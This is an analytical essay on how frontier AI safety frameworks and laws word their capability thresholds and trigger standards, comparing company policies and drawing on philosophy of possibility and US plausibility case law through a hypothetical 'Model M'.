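# What "plausibly reached a dangerous capability threshold" should mean in frontier safety frameworks

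## Capability thresholds and the decisions they trigger

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which capabilities of its most advanced models would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

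The frameworks started as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its own voluntary. They have since gained some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act also build on company frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) divides into two parts. The company specifies in advance the capability level at which continuing without further protection would be too dangerous. It then commits to adding protection, or to stopping, if a model reaches that level.

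In practice, developers often tighten safeguards sooner, because a model *may* have reached the dangerous level or because they cannot rule it out. It is far from obvious what such a finding means, partly because words like "may" and "plausible" appear in several parts of a framework and serve a different purpose in each.

### From threat scenario to safeguards

A framework starts from a threat scenario, which describes how a model might contribute to severe harm: who the attacker is, what steps the attack takes, and which steps the attacker could not manage alone. Developers usually write these scenarios with outside specialists, drawing on past attacks and projections of future models' abilities. They then use the scenario to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, traces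 the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to lead to that harm. Thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Developers use structured tests, called evaluations, to find out how capable a model is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry's own association, describes three common approaches. The least demanding takes days and compares a new model's scores on standard tests with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more demanding approach tests whether the model can supply bottleneck skills, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts think holds attackers back. The most realistic approach simulates a large part of the threat scenario. Novices attempt a harmless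 version of the task, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. Simulations require so many resources that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model.

How much these tests reveal depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model with its ordinary safety training may refuse a question it could answer, so some developers keep versions that rarely refuse. They also try different prompts, attach tools such as web search, and sometimes train the model further on the relevant subject. The Forum advises matching the effort to what a realistic attacker could achieve. That level can rise after release as people outside the company keep finding better techniques, and Google concedes that they may put significantly more effort into this than its own testers do.

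The developer then formally decides whether the model has reached the threshold. This decision, called the determination, takes judgement because no test score translates directly into a yes or a no. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that separate the staff who run the tests from the executives who decide, so that the testers feel less commercial pressure. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes graders' criticism that even this year's fuller frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

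A framework's trigger standard sets how strong the evidence must be before the developer applies safeguards. "Cannot be ruled out" is a much weaker standard than "has reached", so two companies with the same thresholds and test results can act differently if they use different standards. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights, the files that contain everything the model learned in training and that a thief could copy. A developer can also apply provisional safeguards before determining whether the model has reached the threshold, then remove them if the model turns out to be below it. The Forum mentions a version of this in which a company releases a model to a limited group, with safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result, while it finishes testing.

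### Why the thresholds describe capabilities

Frontier safety frameworks base thresholds on what a model can do because the probability of harm is hard to estimate. Regulators in other industries set limits on harm itself. In aviation, they specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, drawing on long records of flights and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has neither, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, and its failures may take forms nobody has seen before. A threshold based on observed harm would also come too late to prevent that harm.

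At the other extreme, a developer could set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. Anyone with the records can measure that, but it is a poor guide to danger, because better training methods keep lowering the computation needed to produce a dangerous model, and many large models are harmless. Capability thresholds fall between the two extremes. Capability bears on harm more directly than computation does, and developers can test for it today. But a capability threshold leaves out much of what determines whether harm follows, such as who has access to the model, what materials they can get and how many people want to do damage. Some developers, including Meta, try to restore part of that context by naming the outcome they fear and asking whether their model would uniquely enable it.

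### What a test can show

Capabilities are easier to test for than harms, but testers cannot observe them directly either. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On this account, a capability is a fact about how the model would behave across a range of conditions, and any test samples only a few of them. Their example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may fail to do so in a badly lit room. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so failure on a test does not show that the capability is missing.

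Success can mislead too. The man might have memorised the vases, and a model might have met the test questions in its training data.

Nobody can responsibly run the real test for the most dangerous capabilities, so testers have to use stand-ins, and the choice of stand-in can change the answer. Harding and Sharadin list the synthesis of new pathogens among the abilities for which a good standard test may never exist. Researchers at Amazon ran into this problem when they asked people with a little scientific training to plan simulated attacks, some with a model's help and some with only public tools such as a search engine. Expert reviewers graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert-level instructions appeared in all four domains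 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which would have worried a developer who looked only at the quality of the model's output. But the researchers could confirm that the model made a material difference only in the radiological domain.

Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, with 15 teams, that found no statistically significant effect of model access on the plans. With so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a useful amount of help. Writing a good plan at a desk also does not show that someone could carry it out. In laboratory trials, the organisers clear away obstacles that a real attacker would face.

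### Model M

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a new model, M. The developer's safety framework includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have a very similar threshold.

The developer has the following evidence:

- On written biology questions Model M scores above the average human expert.
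- In a trial with 40 novices, 20 worked with Model M and 20 with the internet alone on a harmless laboratory task that specialists chose as a stand-in. Nine succeeded with the model and five without it.
- The testers had two weeks. They used a version of the model that does not refuse and gave it search tools, but they had no time to train it further on biology.

Nine successes with Model M against five without it is only weak evidence that the model helps. If it made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in its favour about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference in success rates runs from roughly minus 9 to plus 49 percentage points, so the result is consistent with the model slightly hindering novices or greatly helping them. A larger trial would take eight weeks. The developer has filters ready from an earlier project and could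 switch them on at release.

### Three places for a modal word

Words such as "could", "may" and "plausible" are modal words: they express how possible, likely or necessary something is. The developer of Model M might use one when it defines the threshold:

> "A model is over the threshold if it *could* enable a person with basic training to make a known biological weapon."

Fewer models count as dangerous when a threshold says "would usually" instead of "could". Suppose a developer knows for certain that 3 in 100 novices would succeed with Model M and none would succeed without it. Model M crosses the threshold under "could" but falls far short under "would usually". More testing would not resolve this difference, because the wording sets how much capability counts as dangerous, regardless of how sure anyone is.

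A modal word in the trigger standard does concern how sure the developer is:

> "We apply the filters when a model *may* have reached the threshold."

Changing "may have reached" to "has reached" affects when the developer acts, but not the threshold itself. Given the evidence above, the developer would release Model M with filters under the first wording. Under the second, it would release the model without filters while the larger trial runs.

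Finally, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough:

> "With the filters on, a novice is *unlikely* to get dangerous help from Model M."

If the framework demands "unable" rather than "unlikely", a single trick that gets past the filters is enough to block the release. Whether the model may be released can therefore change while its capabilities stay the same. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards and reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model was highly capable in both cases. An early version with the outer filters off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, so OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. This fixed the safeguards but didn't settle what the underlying model could do.

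"Plausibly reached" belongs in the trigger standard, though this is easy to miss because frameworks often contain hedged language in more than one place. Google, for example, defines its thresholds as levels at which models "may pose" heightened risk, and separately sets alerts for when a model may reach one. A developer with two hedges can apply the same caution twice, by setting a low threshold and then acting on slight evidence that a model has crossed it. It can also make the opposite mistake and, because the definition is already cautious, demand near-certainty before acting.

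OpenAI went through the two stages in public in 2026, and the preliminary finding was already enough to change what it did. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards, partly because of a recent security incident and partly because of preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra "may meet" its highest cybersecurity threshold. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model did meet the threshold and that release would require stronger safeguards.

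### Needless safeguards and late safeguards

A developer who acts on incomplete evidence may mistakenly apply safeguards to a model that never reached the threshold, or fail to apply them in time to one that did.

Needless safeguards cost the developer money and take up its time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Needless safeguards also burden legitimate users. Model M may refuse an innocent question from a student or vaccine researcher, and although some companies exempt trusted users from their filters (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for this), those users must first show that they deserve the trust. Such safeguards may even reduce safety. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the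 weakest protections set the pace.

Late safeguards mostly harm people other than the developer. The victims of a biological attack may never have used the model or heard of the company. Some of the damage is also irreversible, since a developer can add filters to a service it runs but cannot recover stolen weights or instructions that somebody has already saved.

The Frontier Model Forum observes that missing a harmful capability has graver consequences than running additional tests. This supports more testing, but it doesn't show that the second error is always worse, because safeguards are more burdensome than tests. Whether a faint suspicion justifies safeguards depends on how faint it is, how bad the harm would be, and how much the safeguards would restrict legitimate users.

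The exact wording of the trigger standard matters partly because the company that makes the determination bears much of the burden of needless safeguards but probably only a small part of the harm from late ones. A vague standard therefore leaves it room to favour waiting. Provisional safeguards reduce this conflict of interest somewhat. If the developer switches the filters on for Model M and the larger trial finds that the model gives no real help, users will have had eight weeks of unnecessary refusals. Leaving the filters off would give anyone who wanted the model's help eight weeks to get it, if the trial then finds that the model does help.

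## The words current frameworks and laws use

Most current frameworks give little guidance to a developer that can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's rule was to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. Its 2026 rewrite dropped this rule. OpenAI and Google have warning levels for models that may be at a threshold and then rely on judgement, while Meta's wording requires a finding that a model has reached one. California and New York let companies set the standard for when a threshold is triggered. The European Union's code of practice calls for a safety margin but doesn't specify its size.

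### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, relied on tests that the company specified in advance. It also called for a buffer, so that the tests would flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" below the dangerous level. Effective compute expresses an improvement in a model as the increase in training computation that would have produced it, so a better training method can raise it without extra hardware. Anthropic retested after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly avoided being flagged could grow fourfold and still be below the dangerous level at its next test.

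With a buffer like this, the trigger standard didn't need a word such as "may", because the gap between the trigger and the dangerous capability already made it cautious. But Anthropic didn't know how to measure that gap. A year later, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It could not predict with confidence how a model six times larger would perform, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale.

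Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It said it abandoned fixed tests because they might miss new dangers or flag a model long before it was dangerous, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

### "Sufficiently far away"

Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, and it could keep its existing safeguards only if the case succeeded.

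For such a case, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to identify the most likely and consequential ways the model could contribute to harm, then run tests that gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". Researchers had to try, and fail, to bring out those skills in a version of the model without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests.

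Anthropic required only that the model be "unlikely" to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. For automated AI research, if a model couldn't carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic also considered that enough to rule out the much higher thresholds for doing a researcher's job.

Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if the case failed. It would upgrade the safeguards and check that the model did not need the next higher set. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company was "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction".

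Under this rule, the developer of Model M would switch on its filters. The small trial is far from strong evidence that the model can't help novices, and the testers didn't train the model further on biology, as a determined attacker might. Anthropic made the same decision about a real model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that they were needed.

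The affirmative case became harder to make as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it had already decided to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

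### "A strong argument"

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It said it had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as the example. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

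Anthropic had handled this uncertainty internally by applying the safeguards anyway, but that did not help it persuade anyone else. It had hoped to use the crossing of a threshold to press governments and competitors to act, and "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for that. Its other reasons had little to do with evidence. The political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels.

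The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The thresholds remain, and at each one a developer "should make a strong argument" that the danger is contained. For known biological and chemical weapons, the developer has to show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises a company won't follow, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

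The older phrase, "sufficiently far away", set the trigger standard, which governed whether Anthropic could keep treating a model as below the threshold. The newer phrase, "strong argument", mostly concerns what a developer must show once a threshold applies, so it is not simply a stricter version of the older one. The argument can rest on safeguards as well as on the model's limits.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no general rule for a model that might have reached a threshold. Anthropic commits to discussing in its regular risk reports whether "we believe we've crossed" a threshold. Whether a model has done so matters less than it did for known biological and chemical weapons, because the company plans to keep its existing protections regardless of any particular test result.

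Anthropic says it prefers arguments to lists of tests and controls because it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which measures will make the model safe. It had also found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December. The revisions since February have mostly changed procedures and individual thresholds, especially the one for automated research.

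### "Plausible" in Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 uses the word "plausible" mainly in its threshold definitions. A model with wide access to sensitive systems counts as dangerous when it is "plausible" that the model could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Here the word helps set the level of danger that matters, as "could" did in the Model M example.

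One part of the automated-research threshold comes closer to a trigger standard. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the earlier rate, it is "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. The company doesn't have to prove what caused the doubling, and it can act on a forecast.

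In the documents for its planned share offering, Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then said on 10 November 2026 that it had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive filings. Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 9 November, it had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the assessment is about a single model, while the determination is about the direction of the company's research.

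METR's outside review from a few days before, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. METR evidently called the crossing plausible even though most of these researchers thought it probably hadn't happened.

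### OpenAI's indicators

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, uses "plausible" at a still earlier stage, before any threshold exists. Plausibility is one of five criteria a danger must meet before OpenAI formally tracks it and sets thresholds for it. This criterion requires that it be "possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI would enable. It applies to kinds of danger and doesn't address how likely a particular model is to have reached a threshold.

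OpenAI sets two thresholds for the capabilities it tracks. At the High level, a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by giving people with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they could not have got from older tools) in making a known biological weapon. At the Critical level, a model could open up new routes to severe harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development.

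Under the framework, OpenAI also runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it has chosen in advance as signs that a model "may have reached a capability threshold". If a model scores that high, the results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. The score alone does not trigger the safeguards. OpenAI has sometimes acted as a precaution. In July 2025, for example, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

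In OpenAI's framework, a finding that a model "may have reached" a threshold starts an inquiry, whereas Anthropic applied stronger safeguards in 2025 when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached one. For Model M, which scores above the average human expert on the tests, OpenAI's procedure would probably lead to either more research or a precautionary decision by the company, and the indicative threshold doesn't determine which.

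In August 2026, while it was still assessing Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but it still used the Preparedness Framework to make its determination on Astra in September.

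### Google, Meta and xAI

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added another category, tracked capability levels. It sets alert scores to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. These alerts partly serve the purpose of Anthropic's old buffer, since they should come before a model reaches the critical level, but Google doesn't commit to a fixed distance between the two. An alert leads to a response plan, which can include holding back a release or further development until adequate safeguards are ready.

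Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 has no comparable hedge in its trigger standard. Its strictest measures, including a halt to development, apply to a model that Meta has "assessed to have reached" the critical threshold and whose risk it can't reduce. Meta builds caution into the assessment instead, where it can ask for more testing before it decides. The threshold is demanding because a critical model is one that "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. On the evidence so far, Model M would not meet that description, and Meta's wording wouldn't require its developer to act as though it did.

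xAI took a different approach in August 2025 and wrote numbers into its framework. It would release a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about dangerous subjects. A pass shows that the safeguards usually work on those questions. It leaves open what the model could do if somebody removed them, so a developer can apply this rule without ever determining whether the model has a dangerous capability.

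### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they identify models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. This wording describes the danger but does not specify how sure a developer must be that its model has the capability. The Act leaves it to developers to explain how they will apply safeguards based on their assessments.

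If a company's framework for SB 53 promised safeguards for any model that "may have reached" a threshold, the state could enforce that promise. The company could later choose a weaker standard if it published the change and its reasons. Companies can also keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal ones. Anthropic, for example, addresses SB 53's requirements in its Frontier Compliance Framework, so commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not automatically become legal duties.

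The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have set the state's own standard, forbidding developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and replaced the ban with a requirement to publish frameworks.

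The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computational operations. The developer can try to show that the model still poses no systemic risk, which the Act ties to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm on a large scale. As in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the developer has to argue that the stricter treatment is unnecessary. But the Act's trigger is the amount of computation, which is much easier to establish than a dangerous capability.

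The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories divide each risk into tiers, defined at least partly by capability, and decide which tiers are acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They must also act if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

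When they make that determination, signatories must leave a safety margin for improvements to the model after testing, abilities that testers may have failed to bring out, and ways safeguards can fail. Model M's developer would have to account for the model's short testing period and the missing training on biology. The Code revives the idea behind Anthropic's sixfold buffer, but each company must decide how wide an "appropriate" margin is.

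The table sorts the main wording by where it comes in the decision. Words in quotation marks are from the texts.

| Text | What counts as dangerous | When safeguards apply | How good the safeguards must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic training | Unless the model is "sufficiently far away" | Attackers "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently |
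| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significantly help"; for sabotage, "plausible" that the model could do it | No general standard; "observe or expect" for automated research | A "strong argument" that the danger is contained |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | On a finding; "may have reached" prompts review | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google | Levels at which models "may pose" heightened risk | An alert that a level may be near prompts a response plan | Risk reduced to an acceptable level |
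| Meta, 2025 | "Would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | "Assessed to have reached" | Risk reduced to a moderate level |
| California, SB 53 | Capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers that the developer defines | Risk not acceptable, or "reasonably foreseeable" to become so | Risk acceptable, with a safety margin |

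### Who makes the determination

Under each of these company frameworks, the company decides whether its own model has reached a threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the affirmative case had succeeded. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, before releasing the model.

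Under version 3.4, the same two people make the final decision on risk reports. The board and the Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee decides, and a board committee can review the decision. Under Google's early 2025 framework, internal councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, were responsible for approving the response to an alert. At Meta, a leadership team reviews the assessment and can approve the release, require more safeguards or request further tests.

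The laws give outsiders only a limited role in these decisions. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but no state official certifies that a model is below a threshold. The European Commission can decide that a model belongs in the AI Act's systemic-risk category, but the signatories of the Code first judge whether its risks are acceptable. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

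For now, outside reviewers can disagree in public but can't overrule the company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, it saw a private version and other confidential data. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from the published review, and METR was allowed to disclose the removals. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if the company concludes that a model crosses the automated-research threshold and cuts so much from the public report that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. The Trust can request one in other cases.

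## What possible, plausible, probable and ruled out mean

Developers and lawmakers rarely define "may", "plausible" or "cannot rule out". Philosophers have studied these words closely, and American judges have had to define "plausible" because lawsuits depend on it. Roughly, something is possible if the evidence leaves it open, and probable if the evidence makes it more likely than not. "Plausible" seems to mean more than possible and less than probable, but people disagree about what it requires beyond possibility.

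### "May have reached"

Philosophers call something epistemically possible when, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains, a given body of information does not rule it out. "It may have rained yesterday" expresses this kind of possibility, so nobody who knows that it stayed dry can truthfully say it. "It could have rained yesterday" can express another kind, which holds even if everyone knows that it stayed dry.

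A developer who says that Model M may have reached the threshold is therefore describing its own evidence, not an intermediate level of danger in the model. "We cannot rule out that Model M has reached the threshold" makes the same claim. The first phrasing sounds like an early warning and the second like a failed attempt to reassure, but they are logically equivalent. "May have reached the threshold" and "may not have reached the threshold" can also both be true of a model at the same time, as they are of Model M.

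The less a developer knows, the more easily it can make such claims. At the start of a murder inquiry, a detective can say that any of the suspects may be guilty, and evidence then rules some of them out. Similarly, before running any tests, Model M's developer could have said that the model "may have reached" the threshold.

In *Empiricist possibility*, the philosopher Norton objects that epistemic possibility derives possibility from mere ignorance. This is a good objection to treating "may have reached" as a discovery about the model, but it has less force against a developer who is only reporting how far its testing has got. It also helps explain why Anthropic found "we can't rule it out" such a weak argument to put to governments.

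If a developer must apply safeguards only when a model has reached a threshold, it can avoid applying them by skipping the tests. This doesn't work if the developer must apply them whenever a model may have reached the threshold, as Anthropic had to until February 2026.

### Whose knowledge counts

Many philosophers think that whether something "might" be true depends not only on what the speaker knows but also on what the listeners know, or what a wider community such as the scientists in a field knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that shows why. Katie says that Laura might be in the living room. Julia, who knows that Laura flew to Hungary that morning, corrects her, and Katie admits that she was wrong. If Katie had been talking only about what she herself knew, she would have had nothing to take back.

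Model M's testers might find no way to get dangerous help from it while a group of users elsewhere already has a technique that works. The company could then sincerely say that it had ruled out the threshold, but those users would know it was wrong. The decisive information may also be in the company's own files, among thousands of test transcripts that nobody has read, and it is unclear whether "what we know" includes those transcripts.

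The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that it can be false to say something is possible, even if nothing the whole community knows rules it out. In his example, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and concludes that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the log would have shown that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south, so Hacking thinks the mate's statement was false. On his account, something is possible only if no practicable investigation would show that it isn't so.

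Paul Teller replied that he could truthfully say his unborn child might be a boy, even though an easy test would have settled it. Record, in *Technology and Epistemic Possibility*, reconciles the two cases by asking what the speaker's community expects. The crew expects the mate to read the log properly, but Teller's family doesn't expect him to order a test. On Record's definition, a claim is possible for someone if they don't know it to be false and their community's standards don't require a practicable investigation that would prove it false.

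Record's definition can't serve as a trigger standard, because the developer would have to know how the eight-week trial of Model M would turn out before it could say whether the model "may" have reached the threshold. The definition is more useful for criticising excuses. A company that has run none of the tests its field expects can't fairly say that it "cannot rule out" the possibility, only that it has not done so.

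### What it takes to rule something out

Some philosophers say a person has ruled out a possibility if something they know logically entails that it is false. If Sherlock Holmes knows that Adler stole his pipe, he has ruled out that nobody stole it, even if that possibility never occurred to him. The simplest view, that a person must know the possibility is false, is too narrow to cover this case.

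This sets the bar far too high. Fingerprints on the gun, powder burns on the butler's hands and film of the murder would not logically entail that the butler is guilty. No finite set of tests could entail that a model is below a threshold either, since the model might succeed with a prompt that nobody has tried. Every model, even a spam filter from 2010, would therefore count as one that "may have reached" every threshold.

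A probability standard makes it easier to rule a possibility out. The developer picks a threshold, say 5%, and rules out any possibility whose probability falls below it. But later evidence can reverse that decision. For example, a surprising test result might raise the developer's estimate from 3% to 8%. This can't happen if ruling out requires entailment, because then new evidence can only rule out more possibilities.

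Michael Huemer proposes that to rule something out, a person needs enough justification to disbelieve it and regard the question as settled. How much is enough depends on the context. A careful company would want to use the phrase in a similar way, because a test result that settles a question about spelling may not settle one about pathogens. Someone still has to specify how much justification is enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly did this with the word "unlikely", but the phrase "to our satisfaction" left the standard to the company.

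In conversation, "may" implies more than strict possibility. "I know that I own a cat, but I might not own a cat" sounds absurd, even though hardly anyone could strictly prove that they own a cat. Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew's explanation is that almost everything is possible in the strict sense, so people normally mention a possibility only when they have some reason to take it seriously. Anyone who read OpenAI's announcement that Astra "may meet" a threshold would have assumed, correctly, that the company had such a reason. A developer that says "plausibly" instead of "may" commits itself to having a reason to take the possibility seriously.

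### Plausible claims in court

American federal courts use plausibility to decide whether a lawsuit can proceed beyond the complaint, the document that opens it. In the leading case, telephone and internet customers accused four regional phone companies of conspiring to keep new competitors out and to avoid competing in one another's territory. The customers had no direct evidence of an agreement, so they inferred one from the fact that the companies had all behaved in the same way.

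In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, Justice Souter (2007) held for the Supreme Court that this was not enough. The companies' behaviour was consistent with a conspiracy, but equally consistent with each company acting in its own interests. They had started as government-sanctioned monopolies and had an obvious reason to stay in their own territories. A complaint needs facts that suggest an agreement, rather than facts "merely consistent with" one, and these customers had not moved their claims "across the line from conceivable to plausible".

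Souter was just as clear that plausible doesn't mean probable, writing that the standard "does not impose a probability requirement". The facts have to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence, will reveal proof of the agreement. If they do, the case can go ahead even if the judge thinks the customers will probably lose.

Two years later, the Court applied the same test to a suit by Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, who accused senior officials of discrimination. The FBI had detained thousands of Arab Muslim men during its investigation. According to FindLaw's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary*, the majority thought that these detentions did not plausibly suggest deliberate discrimination, given who had carried out the attacks. Under the opinion, as reprinted in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*,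 a claim needs "more than a sheer possibility" of wrongdoing, and judges use their experience and common sense to decide the rest.

The plausibility standard in *Twombly* leaves a lot to common sense. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that the phone companies' conduct was also entirely consistent with an illegal agreement. He thought the majority had accepted the innocent explanation from the companies' lawyers before any executive had to answer a question under oath. He would have required some response from the companies and controlled the cost of discovery.

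Souter's test is still useful for Model M. A developer would expect its high scores on written biology questions if the model could help a novice make a weapon, but also if it had learned the contents of many textbooks and could do nothing of practical use. On their own, the scores are therefore like the phone companies' parallel behaviour. The novice trial is more suggestive, because textbook knowledge alone doesn't explain why more people would succeed at the laboratory task. But chance remains a fairly good explanation of nine successes against five.

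A judge deciding whether a claim is plausible assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers only what they suggest, whereas a developer also has to question its own test results. A judge's finding that a claim is plausible only allows an inquiry to begin, so a framework could use the legal standard almost unchanged to decide when to test a model further. It would need a separate argument for using the same standard to restrict what users can do.

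### Plausible dangers

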